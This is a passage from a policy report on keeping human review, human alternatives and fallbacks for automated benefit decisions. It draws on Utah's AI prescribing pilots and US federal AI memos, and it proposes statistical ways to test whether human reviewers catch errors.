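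The duties change if the agency builds or adapts the system itself. Under Colorado's law, an organisation that develops a system only for its own internal use is not a developer, so nobody has to write the documentation. An organisation that buys a general document reader and deliberately turns it into a system for deciding eligibility may become the developer. In both cases, the agency should write the instructions it would have demanded from a supplier, because its caseworkers need them just as much.

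### Testing the human route

The White House wanted organisations to test not only the automated system but also whether people who have trouble with it can use the human alternative, since they are the most likely to need it. Recruiting volunteers through a website would miss many of these people. The agency could instead find participants through legal aid offices, libraries and homeless shelters, including people who have no smartphone, get paid in cash, have recently changed their name or speak little English.

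It should then ask them to get a decision, not just comment on the form. Suppose that of 30 people who fail the online application, 22 get a decision from a caseworker, five give up while on hold, and three go to a local office where the clerk sends them back to the website. The five who gave up need a shorter queue or a callback. The other three cases show that the counter staff don't know the human route exists, a problem no test of the software would reveal.

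The agency should be wary of test results from elsewhere. The White House warned against assuming that results from one location or use carry over to another. A system that works well in a state where most tenants have one employer may do badly in one where many have three.

Outsiders can look for weaknesses that ordinary applicants wouldn't find. In an update on the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions an independent test by people who tried to make the software misbehave. They found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. A similar test for the rent agency should include the hand-offs, where fraudsters may find weaker checks.

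The agency also needs to rehearse an outage. On an ordinary working day, it could disconnect the software for four hours and have staff process the real applications that arrive. Staff may find that they can't open tenants' records without the software, or that the list of urgent cases exists only inside it. After reconnecting the software, they should check that it doesn't pay or refuse anyone twice. A rehearsal will also show whether borrowed staff have working passwords, though it won't provide the extra staff needed for a long outage.

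The agency should run these tests to find problems before tenants who need the supplement do. The developer should be on hand to fix any faults, and the agency should keep a report that lists each failure, the repair and the result of the retest.

### Launching with a person available

From the first day, people need to know that software will be used in the decision and that they can reach a caseworker. The White House called for brief, clear notices and for organisations to check that users understand them. The Colorado General Assembly's requirements for advance notice are less demanding. A deployer must state that it uses the technology and explain how to get more information, but can do so through a prominent public posting or link. The notice must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, but it needn't mention a human alternative. The rent agency should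 also put the caseworkers' telephone number on the first screen of the application and on every refusal letter.

The people who deal with the results also need to know which decisions were automated. Doctronic proposes marking each automated renewal so that pharmacists can see where it came from and refer any doubtful one to a doctor. The rent agency could mark its decisions in the same way for housing advisers, who may notice an odd refusal before the tenant does.

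Applicants will probably ask for more help in the first months than later, so the agency shouldn't dismiss caseworkers on launch day. It could start in one county and keep the old process everywhere else. Independent helpers can do some of this work. For 2022 health insurance, the federal government increased funding so that organisations could train more than 1,500 "navigators", who help people find and sign up for coverage. A navigator can help people complete the online form and tell them how to reach someone who can change a decision.

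Caseworkers should practise on past cases, including some where the software was wrong, before they review live ones. The White House wanted training repeated to keep it up to date with the system. The service manager is responsible for staffing and training, and keeps the staff rota, the training register and a dated copy of each notice as records. If the agency launches without these arrangements, people who telephone may not reach anyone who can change a decision.

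### Loosening review in stages

At launch, the agency has only test results to judge the system by, so it could have caseworkers check every decision before it takes effect and relax the checks as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a second prescribing pilot, which began in October 2026. In the pilot, an app from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults without an appointment. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines.

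For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one doctor, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, describes approval by two doctors, then reviews at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month plus every case with an escalation or side effect. Doctors who review prescriptions daily can stop a bad one much sooner than doctors who review them weekly.

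ABC News reports that before each step, the company must reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. These conditions are sensible for acne cream, but a benefits agency would need stronger ones.

A hundred cases are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Doctors already have good reason to expect a very low rate for a mild skin treatment. But a 3% chance that a rent supplement decision leads to a wrongful eviction would be intolerable, so the agency would have to review several thousand decisions before it relaxed its checks.

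A high overall agreement rate can also hide frequent disagreement over refusals. Suppose caseworkers review 75 approvals and 25 refusals made by the software. If they agree with every approval but only 20 of the refusals, overall agreement is 95%, even though they consider one refusal in five wrong. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires separate monthly agreement rates for accepted and denied requests. The rent agency should also set a separate condition for refusals.

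It matters who the reviewers are and what they can see. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases behind the five-month results. One of the doctors overseeing the acne pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser. Such doctors may be careful, but their employer benefits when they agree with the software. Doctronic's doctors also based their 91% agreement on information the software had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) recommended encouraging Doctronic to consult the patient's existing health record, without strictly requiring it. At the rent agency, a caseworker from outside the project should investigate some cases from scratch and contact the tenant, as the original caseworkers would have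 done.

The evidence has to cover each kind of case. Doctronic's proposal has a doctor check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Checking each class is better, because 250 patients might nearly all take the same few common medicines. Similarly, a thousand applications from salaried tenants wouldn't show that the software can handle a self-employed one. The agency could relax its checks for salaried tenants first.

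The agency should also wait until most appeals from one stage have finished before starting the next, because a tenant who is wrongly refused may take weeks to appeal.

The agency should focus its checks on the mistakes that do the most harm, which differ from those in Utah's acne pilot. In that pilot, the main danger is a mistaken prescription, so doctors check the prescriptions the app issues. In a benefits system, a mistaken refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken payment. The agency could therefore move fairly quickly to sampling approvals, while caseworkers continue, perhaps permanently, to read every refusal before it takes effect.

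Sampling refusals would also delay the discovery of a fault. With 500 refusals a month, a 10% sample contains 50. If a fault raised the share of wrong refusals from 2% to 6%, the sample would contain an average of three wrong refusals instead of one. Even if caseworkers caught every error in the sample, they would find three or more in only about 58% of months. The system would wrongly refuse 30 people a month instead of ten.

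The agency should decide in advance what would restore full review. The conditions ABC News reports for the acne pilot cover only moving forward. In the Doctronic pilot, the state can modify or cancel the arrangement if the software misses its safety benchmarks, and either side can end it at any time. For the rent agency, a single eviction after a wrongful refusal should immediately restore full review for similar cases. So should a fall in agreement on refusals below the level that allowed the last step, an unexplained rise in successful appeals, or a major software update. Each step forward should require a signature, but the return to full review should be automatic because a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to wait for another month's figures.

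Someone outside the project should also be able to restore full review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal and that it would require consistent safety before moving to the next phase. That answered the immediate worry about patients. But the board can only advise, and TechTarget reports that it complained that it learned of the agreement only after the pilot had launched. The rent agency could let its head of appeals restore full review, since that person sees the mistakes first and isn't responsible for the savings.

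### Running the human route and paying for it

Once the system is running, the agency has to know whether people who ask for a person get one. The White House wanted organisations to publish the number and type of requests, how many were repeats, and the average and longest waits. Repeat requests are particularly informative. If a tenant rings three times about the same refusal, the telephone records will show three answered calls, though probably nobody has solved her problem. The longest wait matters because an average of four days can conceal someone who has waited ten weeks. (Deciding how good these figures need to be is a separate task.)

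The agency should also track whether automation brings the benefits it expected. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received safety reports but had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Putting safety first makes sense, but a benefits agency can easily record waiting times from the first day and compare them with the 19 days it measured before automating.

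Caseworkers' corrections should go back to the developer so that the software doesn't keep making the same errors. Suppose caseworkers reverse 14 refusals in a month because the software has mistaken tenants' deposits for their monthly rent. A senior caseworker should first confirm each correction, because software trained on reviewers' mistakes would learn to repeat them. The agency should then send the developer the examples, with personal details removed, and the developer should repair the fault. The agency also has to search for other tenants affected by it, since most of them won't have appealed.

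The service manager should keep a register that records each fault, when the developer learned of it, when the repair arrived and how many old decisions the agency reopened. Without this register, caseworkers may quietly compensate for a bad system, and their low error rate will make the software look better than it is.

All this depends on the agency keeping its caseworkers. The White House wanted organisations to maintain the human process, and any automated processes associated with it, for as long as the automated system is in use. For the rent agency, these include the telephone menu that leads to a caseworker and the online appeal form.

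Ordinary budget decisions put the most pressure on this rule. If the agency cuts its team of twelve by 5% a year for five years, about nine will remain, though no single cut would look dangerous. A recession would make matters worse, because tax revenue falls just as more tenants need help. If monthly applications rose by 30%, each of the nine caseworkers would have about 72 refusals to read a month, up from 42 at the start. They would probably read them faster and catch fewer errors.

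One remedy is to include the human route in the software's running costs from the start, so that nobody can later call it an optional extra. A stronger remedy is to tie the software's powers to the number of staff. If there were too few caseworkers to review every refusal within, say, ten days, the software could still approve applications but not refuse them. The budget office would then have to weigh the savings from cutting staff against the harm of leaving difficult cases undecided. The rule would also need to include provisional payments for people who wait too long.

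A fixed minimum number of staff would be harder to defend. If the software improved and requests for a person fell by half, the agency would be paying idle staff. The White House wanted availability to be proportionate to a system's potential effect on people, which doesn't require staffing to stay the same. The agency could share caseworkers with another benefit programme, as long as they kept the training and authority to decide rent cases. It can't guarantee any of this if the legislature cuts its budget, but it can publish the expected effect on waiting times before the vote.

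### Deciding which updates reopen the check

The agency has to choose which tests to repeat after each change, because repeating all of them would keep it from installing security patches, and repeating none would soon leave it relying on tests of software it no longer used. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that once an organisation has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original version received.

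The Colorado General Assembly defines a "material update" as any update that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use or stated intended use. Changes to the model's parameters, default settings or documentation can qualify. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect. Developers can give notice through public release notes if they tell each deployer directly that the notes are out.

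For the rent agency, the definition has two weaknesses. The developer judges what is material and may not know that a small change to how the software reads dates will affect tenants with weekly pay. Notice "within a reasonable time" could also arrive after the update. The agency may also make changes that no developer would report, such as raising the income limit, redesigning the application form or lowering the confidence threshold to save staff time. Any of these could affect people more than a new version of the software.

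The agency should therefore sort changes by their effect on applicants, whoever makes them. It need only log a new colour on the login page, but it must compare the old and new versions on stored cases when a change could alter decisions. Suppose it runs 1,000 past applications through both versions and 12 results differ, including nine approvals that became refusals. A caseworker should read all 12 files before the agency installs the new version, even though that version may well be more accurate overall.

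The comparison should include hand-offs to caseworkers. If the new version is generally more confident, the 95% threshold that used to send them 600 cases a month might now send them 150. The work would seem to have become easier, but the software might just be overconfident.

A system should go back to testing with real people and to full human review when it is given a new use or a new group of applicants. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, limits the company to the services in its proposal and requires every party to sign any amendment, so Nolla couldn't start prescribing oral medicines just by updating the app.

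Someone who didn't order the change should decide which tests it needs. The proof is a list of versions, with the date, reason and test results for each. Colorado requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after each decision, and these may include version identifiers and change logs. The agency will need these records to find everyone affected by a faulty version. It must also tell caseworkers what has changed, so that they know which mistakes to look for.

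### Retiring the system

When the agency replaces the software after six years, 100 tenants have appeals in progress and others still have time to appeal recent refusals. Read literally, the White House rule would protect the human process only while the old system is in use, so the agency could close it as soon as it switches that system off. A better rule would keep the human process open until people can no longer challenge any of the old system's decisions.

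The caseworkers will need to be able to open the old logs and documents without the old software, and at least one of them should remember how it worked. Three years may be too short to keep the records, because the agency might try to recover an overpayment later than that, and Michigan took far longer to compensate people for its false fraud findings. But the files contain payslips and family details that the agency shouldn't keep without a reason. It could keep each file until the last date on which the tenant could bring a claim or the agency could demand money, then delete it.

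People who already receive the supplement shouldn't have to apply again when the agency changes supplier. The transfer should include corrections made by caseworkers, or the new system may import the original mistake and refuse the same tenant again. It should also include each person's arrangements, such as a request for letters in large print or a choice to deal with a caseworker. The agency is responsible for the transfer but needs cooperation from the old developer, which is losing a customer, so the contract has to cover the transfer. To show that everyone has been accounted for, the agency can keep a list of every open case and current recipient, with the name of whoever now handles each one.

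Some systems end with little warning. Utah's acne pilot is due to run until 5 October 2027, but ASCO AI in Oncology quotes the law professor Sara Gerke asking whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review before launch. A state can waive its own rules, but not federal ones. If a federal regulator stopped the app, patients partway through treatment would need a doctor to take over their prescriptions at short notice. The rent agency should likewise keep a current list of everyone who depends on its system, in a form its caseworkers could use immediately if the developer went out of business.

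A closing report helps whoever runs the next system. Doctronic must send Utah such a report within 30 days of the agreement's end, covering harm to users, complaints and legal action. Some harm may take longer than that to appear. A tenant, for example, might not learn of a mistaken refusal until a new landlord checks her record. The agency should therefore publish an address for late complaints and have a caseworker read them.

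## How an assessment can test whether the arrangements are adequate

NTIA did not define "adequate", so an agency can prepare everything it needs at each stage of the lifecycle and still not know whether its arrangements are adequate. An assessor has to replace the word with questions she can answer from evidence and decide how closely to examine the arrangements.

### Three depths of check

An assessor can read what an agency has written about an arrangement, try it out, or find out what difference it made to people. Suppose the state agency that pays a rent supplement has a telephone line for tenants who want a caseworker. An assessor who only reads the documents finds the number on the refusal letter and the procedures in a manual. This takes an hour and shows that someone planned the line.

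At the second depth, testers ring the line 40 times over two weeks, at different hours and in more than one language. They reach a person 31 times, but that person can reopen a refusal in only 24 of those calls. The line therefore works in 60% of test calls, which the assessor could not have learned from the manual. TSA's written opt-out from face scans similarly differed from what travellers found at airports.

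At the third depth, the assessor estimates what share of wrong refusals the agency corrects. She draws 200 refusals at random from a period old enough for appeals to have finished, and experienced staff investigate each one from scratch. They find 12 wrong refusals, three of which the agency had already corrected. The agency therefore corrected a quarter of the wrong refusals in the sample, but with so few errors the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 53%. A sample of 1,000 with the same proportions would narrow the range to about 16% to 37%, but staff would have to investigate five times as many cases.

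The third check includes tenants who never rang, so it is the best evidence of whether the arrangements protect people. But it doesn't show why nine errors went uncorrected. The tenants may not have known about the line, or they may have rung and spoken to a caseworker who missed the mistake. To find out, the assessor has to go back to the second depth.

Much of the usual advice on reporting covers only a description of the arrangements. Oesterling and colleagues recommend that organisations report when people can ask for a human, which parts of the system that human replaces, and what training the staff have. A manager could answer all three without checking how the arrangements work in practice. The White House went further and called for "demonstrably effective" ways to opt out.

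### Measures for the seven criteria

The White House listed seven qualities that human consideration and fallback should have, but didn't say how to score them. The table gives one possible measure of each for the rent agency.

| Criterion | Measure | Source of evidence | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate: more help where more is at stake | Caseworker hours per 100 refusals, by severity of the consequences | Staff rota and case counts | Staff on the rota may spend the time on other work |
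| Accessible: easy to find and use | Share of people who fail online but get a decision from a caseworker | Trials with people who have trouble with the website | Volunteers have already heard that the human route exists |
| Convenient: not much harder than the automated route | Extra time, travel and cost for the applicant | Matched test applications by both routes | A short form may lead to several letters asking for more |
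| Equitable: fair outcomes and access for different groups | Reversals per 1,000 refusals in each group | Case records and a fresh look at a sample | Groups may differ in how many of their refusals were wrong |
| Timely: finished soon enough to help | Share of cases finished before the rent is due | Times of the first request and the final payment | The agency may stop the clock at its first reply |
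| Effective: a reversal takes full effect | Share of reversals that reach every linked record within a week | A sample of reversals traced through each record | The agency can't see a landlord's or credit agency's records |
| Maintained: still there while the system is in use | The other six measures, repeated every quarter | Earlier reports and budgets | Requests may fall because people have given up |

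Average response times can easily mislead because they normally cover only finished cases. If an agency closes 90 of 100 requests in an average of five days, it can report a five-day average even though the other ten people have been waiting for 50 days. Including their wait so far raises the average to 9.5 days, and it will keep rising until their requests are dealt with.

To test for equity, the assessor should start with everyone who was refused, not just those who appealed. Suppose caseworkers reverse 20% of appeals from English speakers and 20% from Spanish speakers, but 10% of refused English speakers appeal and only 2% of refused Spanish speakers do. Despite the equal reversal rates, the agency corrects 20 of every 1,000 refusals for English speakers and four of every 1,000 for Spanish speakers.

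To judge whether the arrangements are proportionate, an assessment needs a figure for staff time, because an agency can make its software look more accurate by giving staff more of the hard cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the software's accuracy and people's limited effort.

Staffing is also the main threat to the last criterion. Will (2026) reported in October, in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had called keeping people involved untenable. An assessor who visited before such cuts would have seen a different service, so a single good result shouldn't be relied on for long.

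The White House defined "effective" narrowly, as whether the organisation carries out a reversal. An agency could carry out every reversal even if its reviewers almost never noticed a mistake. The White House covered reviewers' performance separately, under training and assessment, so an assessor who checked only the seven criteria could miss it.

Its list of what to publish has the same gap. Although the principle itself mentions outcomes and effectiveness, the list doesn't include how many decisions reviewers changed or how many errors they missed. Under the list, organisations should report the number of requests, waiting times, who chooses the human alternative, how much extra burden it involves, and whether people understand the opt-out notice. They should publish this information at regular intervals in machine-readable form.

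### Two agencies with the same overturn rate

An assessment can also measure the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. This rate is easy to collect, but an assessor can't tell from it alone whether reviewers are doing their job.

Suppose two agencies each have staff review 10,000 refusals, and that staff never reverse a correct one.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
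| Wrong refusals | 200 | 900 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 20% |
| Refusals overturned | 180 | 180 |
| Overturn rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 20 | 720 |

Agency A and Agency B would publish identical overturn rates, even though Agency B leaves 36 times as many people wrongly refused. Agency A has good software and careful reviewers, while Agency B has poor software and reviewers who approve nearly everything the software decides.

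A high overturn rate is also hard to interpret. The high rate in Medicare Advantage could mean that the denials were careless or that only people with strong cases appealed. A rising rate might mean that the software has got worse or that the reviewers have started to read the files.

The records may also leave out some cases where staff disagreed with the system. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites research showing that staff who operate a system can choose not to use it. If caseworkers ignore the software's recommendation and write their own decisions, a report that counts clicks on an "override" button won't include those decisions.

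### Planting known errors

To tell the two agencies apart, the assessor needs some cases whose correct answers she already knows. She can mix them in with the real ones and count how many errors the reviewers catch. Airport security agencies use the same method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

At the rent agency, the assessor could take closed cases, change the names, and introduce the kinds of mistake that the software has made before, such as reading five weeks' pay as a month's. The cases would reach caseworkers in the usual queue and format. A separate program would intercept the decisions on these cases so that no letter went out and no payment changed. The assessor should never put an error into a live case, because a tenant could lose her home if the caseworker missed the error. Caseworkers should be told that tests happen, but not which cases are tests,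 and they should see their results afterwards.

The planted errors must also be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. The agency refuses about 500 applications a month. If the assessor adds ten planted errors a month, roughly one refusal in 50 will be a test, and she will need ten months to collect 100 results.

Suppose the caseworkers catch 88 of the 100. Their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 errors would have given a different count. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. If p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

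(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 80% to 93%. The assessor can reasonably report that the caseworkers catch at least 80% of errors of these kinds, but not that they catch 90%.

A smaller test can support a limited claim, such as that a caseworker catches more than 80% of errors. If her true catch rate were exactly 80%, she would catch 14 errors out of 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8 to the power of 14). This is below the usual 5% threshold, so a perfect score on 14 errors shows, at 95% confidence, that her rate is above 80%. A perfect score on 13 isn't enough, because she would get one 5.5% of the time. If she misses one error, she needs to catch 21 out of 22.

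Good reviewers often fail a small test. A caseworker who catches 90% of errors would catch all 14 only about 23% of the time. A perfect score is also weaker evidence when many people take the test. If all twelve of the agency's caseworkers had a true catch rate of 80%, there would be a 42% chance of at least one scoring 14 out of 14. The agency shouldn't use a test this short to rank or discipline individuals.

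Even 100 results show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. A test full of misread payslips wouldn't show whether they can spot a faulty rule. Michigan's investigators might have passed such a test while applying the same wage averaging as the computer. The assessor can add errors found through successful appeals and in the refusals that staff investigated from scratch, but she can't include errors that nobody has discovered.

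### Reading the overturn rate after the test

A reviewer could catch every planted error by reversing every refusal, so the assessor also needs refusals that she knows to be correct. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reverse four out of 200, or 2%. She can now estimate e, the share of refusals that are wrong. If r is the overturn rate, and c and f are again the shares of wrong refusals corrected and correct refusals reversed, then

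e = (r − f) / (c − f)

If caseworkers overturn 88% of wrong refusals (c) and 2% of correct ones (f), an overall overturn rate of 6% implies that about 4.7% of refusals are wrong. In 10,000 refusals, the caseworkers would correct 409 errors, miss 56 and reverse 191 correct decisions. Nearly a third of the 600 reversals would therefore be mistakes, though all of them might seem to show careful review.

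This estimate depends heavily on f, and four mistakes in 200 cases are too few to measure f precisely. Its true value could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%, and across that range the estimate of e falls from 6% to 1.2%. The uncertainty in c matters much less, moving the estimate of e only between 4.4% and 5.1%. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore test more correct refusals than planted errors. The formula also works only if caseworkers review every refusal or a random sample, and the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

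### What existing assessments cover

Several governments and institutes have written assessments that touch on human alternatives, consideration or fallbacks. Most rely on what the organisation being assessed writes about itself.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is the firmest proposal on opting out. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote it for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The framework starts with a questionnaire on the risks of the planned system, including whether people can opt out. If they can't, the project team is instructed to reconsider the project. The team answers the questionnaire during planning, when it can still change its plans easily.

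The questionnaire generates its report from simple conditional rules, so a team that answers "yes" because it has an email address for complaints won't trigger the instruction. A later stage could expose this weakness, because the team must build an "assurance case", a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. An assessor could require test calls, rather than the manual, as evidence for the claim that "tenants can reach a caseworker". Leslie and colleagues also want affected people to take part in the assessment, and those people could point out that nobody reads the emails.

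Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that it converts answers about the stakes, the system's abilities and how reversible its decisions are into a risk score, which determines the safeguards a department must adopt. A department can lower its score through two pages of questions on mitigation, including whether people can challenge a decision and whether staff can override the system. Many questions have a text box for explanation, but what the department writes there doesn't affect the score, so it gets the same credit for an appeals process that takes two years as for one that takes two weeks.

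Friedler and Selbst also point out that a single score encourages trade-offs. A department with no way to override the system could partly offset that with good marks for data quality. But departments have to publish the completed questionnaire, so an applicant who has waited a year can compare her experience with the department's answers.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, including for how long and how often, and who may be harmed and in what ways. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs,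 including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

A benefits office could meet the complaint-mechanism requirement in Article 27 of the EU AI Act with a paragraph about its complaints desk. The article doesn't require an opt-out, a time limit for complaints or evidence that anyone has tried the desk. The deployer must, however, notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results and update the assessment when the facts change. How much the assessment reveals will depend on whether the authority asks follow-up questions.

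### The two federal memos

Part of the Blueprint's fifth principle became binding on US federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the President's policies, set minimum practices for their use of AI in its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst show that the memo repeats some of the Blueprint's phrases, including "fallback and escalation system". Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10.

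In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, in which OMB kept the right to a human review but dropped the general right to opt out.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opt-out to a human alternative | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Tell people about an adverse decision that resulted from AI | Yes | No |
| Provide timely human review and a chance to appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
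| Find another form of human oversight if an appeal is impossible | Yes | No separate duty |
| Build in a fail-safe against significant harm | Yes, where a person can't step in at once | Yes, when practicable and consistent with existing practice |

The opt-out in M-24-10 had large exceptions. It didn't apply to AI that agencies used solely to detect fraud, protect against cyberattacks or conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. Someone wrongly flagged for fraud by this software would still have had to rely on an appeal.

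Losing the notice may matter more than losing the opt-out. People who receive a refusal letter can often appeal under other laws, but if the letter doesn't mention AI, they and their advisers won't know to ask whether the software misread a document.

M-25-21 also requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, potential impacts, costs and reassessment schedule. This list has no separate item for waiting times, access to a person or the results of appeals. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

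### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the system. They report their progress in public inventories of their AI uses. In OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the two questions closest to item (f) are whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe and whether people have an established process for appealing. Both are multiple choice, and agencies have to answer them only for fully deployed high-impact systems. No field covers how many people appealed, how long they waited or how many succeeded.

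FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of State gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update.

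Other agencies removed systems from the high-impact category, which meant that the minimum practices no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since a tool that helps staff write documents seldom decides anything about a member of the public. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* likewise treats drafting job announcements as generally not high-impact. But an assessor should check each reclassification, because it removes the agency's duty to offer an appeal without requiring any improvement to the appeal process.

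Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact systems, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that tallies OMB's data. They called the process "in progress" for 78 systems, marked 34 as not applicable and left 317 blank. Many of the blanks probably belong to systems that didn't have to answer, but even among the 128 with an answer, only one in eight had an established process. The figures don't measure whether any of the 16 processes works.

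Friedler and Selbst give a reason OMB's questions stop there. Agencies use AI for tasks as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and OMB doesn't have experts in all of these subjects. It needs requirements it can check easily, so it mostly checks whether agencies followed a procedure rather than what the procedure achieved.

### False assurance

An assessment that only reviews documents can be worse than none if it persuades officials that a weak system is safe. Friedler and Selbst found that, in the 2024 inventory, the Department of Justice had entered "None" as the key risks of every system in use that it had to assess. These included ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and has a known problem with false alerts. On the same form, Veterans Affairs wrote at length about how its suicide-risk model might mislead doctors. An assessment that only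 counted completed forms would have given both departments the same top rating.

In 2026, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, while the agency's inventory listed the system's independent review as incomplete and its monitoring plans as in progress.

One remedy is to have outsiders do the testing, choosing their own cases and arriving without notice, because they have less reason to avoid bad news. The reviewer in M-25-21 is independent of the system's development but works for the agency that wants to use it. Outsiders can do some of this work without permission, as the Algorithmic Justice League did when it surveyed air travellers. They can't plant errors in a caseworker's queue or reopen old refusals without the agency's cooperation, so the law or the contract has to give them access. An outside assessor who depends on the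 agency for her next contract may still be reluctant to fail it.

People can check the figures against their own experience and last year's results only if agencies publish them. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. Wilkinson (2026) reported in October, in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, that the department's new AI policy also lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements.

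Agencies can also improve a published figure without improving the service. If the rent agency has to publish how quickly it answers the telephone, it can hire people who pick up within a minute and tell callers to try the website. Test calls would expose this, so published figures and independent testing work better together.

If publication is voluntary, an agency that plants errors and reports that its staff missed 12% of them will look worse than one that has never tested its staff, though it probably runs the better service. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every comparable agency to run the same test and publish the result. It should also require each agency to state how it got its figures, so that no one treats having an appeals process as evidence that the process corrects mistakes.

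## Fitting the requirement to the risks of each use

Someone has to decide which automated systems need a human alternative, human consideration and a fallback, and how much of each. For example, planting errors in a caseworker's queue to test whether the caseworker catches them is worth the effort for a rent supplement, but not for a shop's chatbot. In question 17 of its 2023 consultation, NTIA asked how accountability measures should vary with risk.

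NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) summarises ten areas of broad agreement among commenters, who mostly wanted requirements to vary with risk. NTIA concluded that tiers would keep obligations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. Commenters also wanted additional measures for particular sectors, because AI in health, education, employment, finance and transport carries particular risks. NTIA wrote that support for more scrutiny came from "different constituencies", and it did not present tiers as a demand from business alone.

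None of the ten areas concerns human alternatives, consideration or fallbacks, so the summary supports tiers in general but doesn't show where item (f) fits. One option would be to require the three arrangements only where the known risks of a use justify them. Businesses have a reason to want this, since they would otherwise pay staff to back up harmless software. Claimants do too, because a caseworker who has to check the wording of automatic appointment reminders has less time to read refusals.

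### Failures nobody foresaw

Known risks are a good guide to where people need a human alternative. The heart clinic knows that its model is biased against one group, so it knows which patients should be able to ask for a doctor. Known risks are a much worse guide to where fallbacks are needed, because fallbacks exist partly for failures that nobody foresaw. If an agency has to provide fallbacks only for the faults on its list, it will have none for an unlisted fault, and its staff will have had no practice in spotting that fault.

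This can happen to a company that plans ahead. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals but was not ready for so many cars to request confirmation at once. In Michigan, the wage averaging that led to many of the false fraud findings would not have been on any list of faults, because the agency thought it was the correct procedure.

An organisation can roughly estimate how many of its future failures will be of a new kind. A method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next event is of an unseen kind at

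(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events seen)

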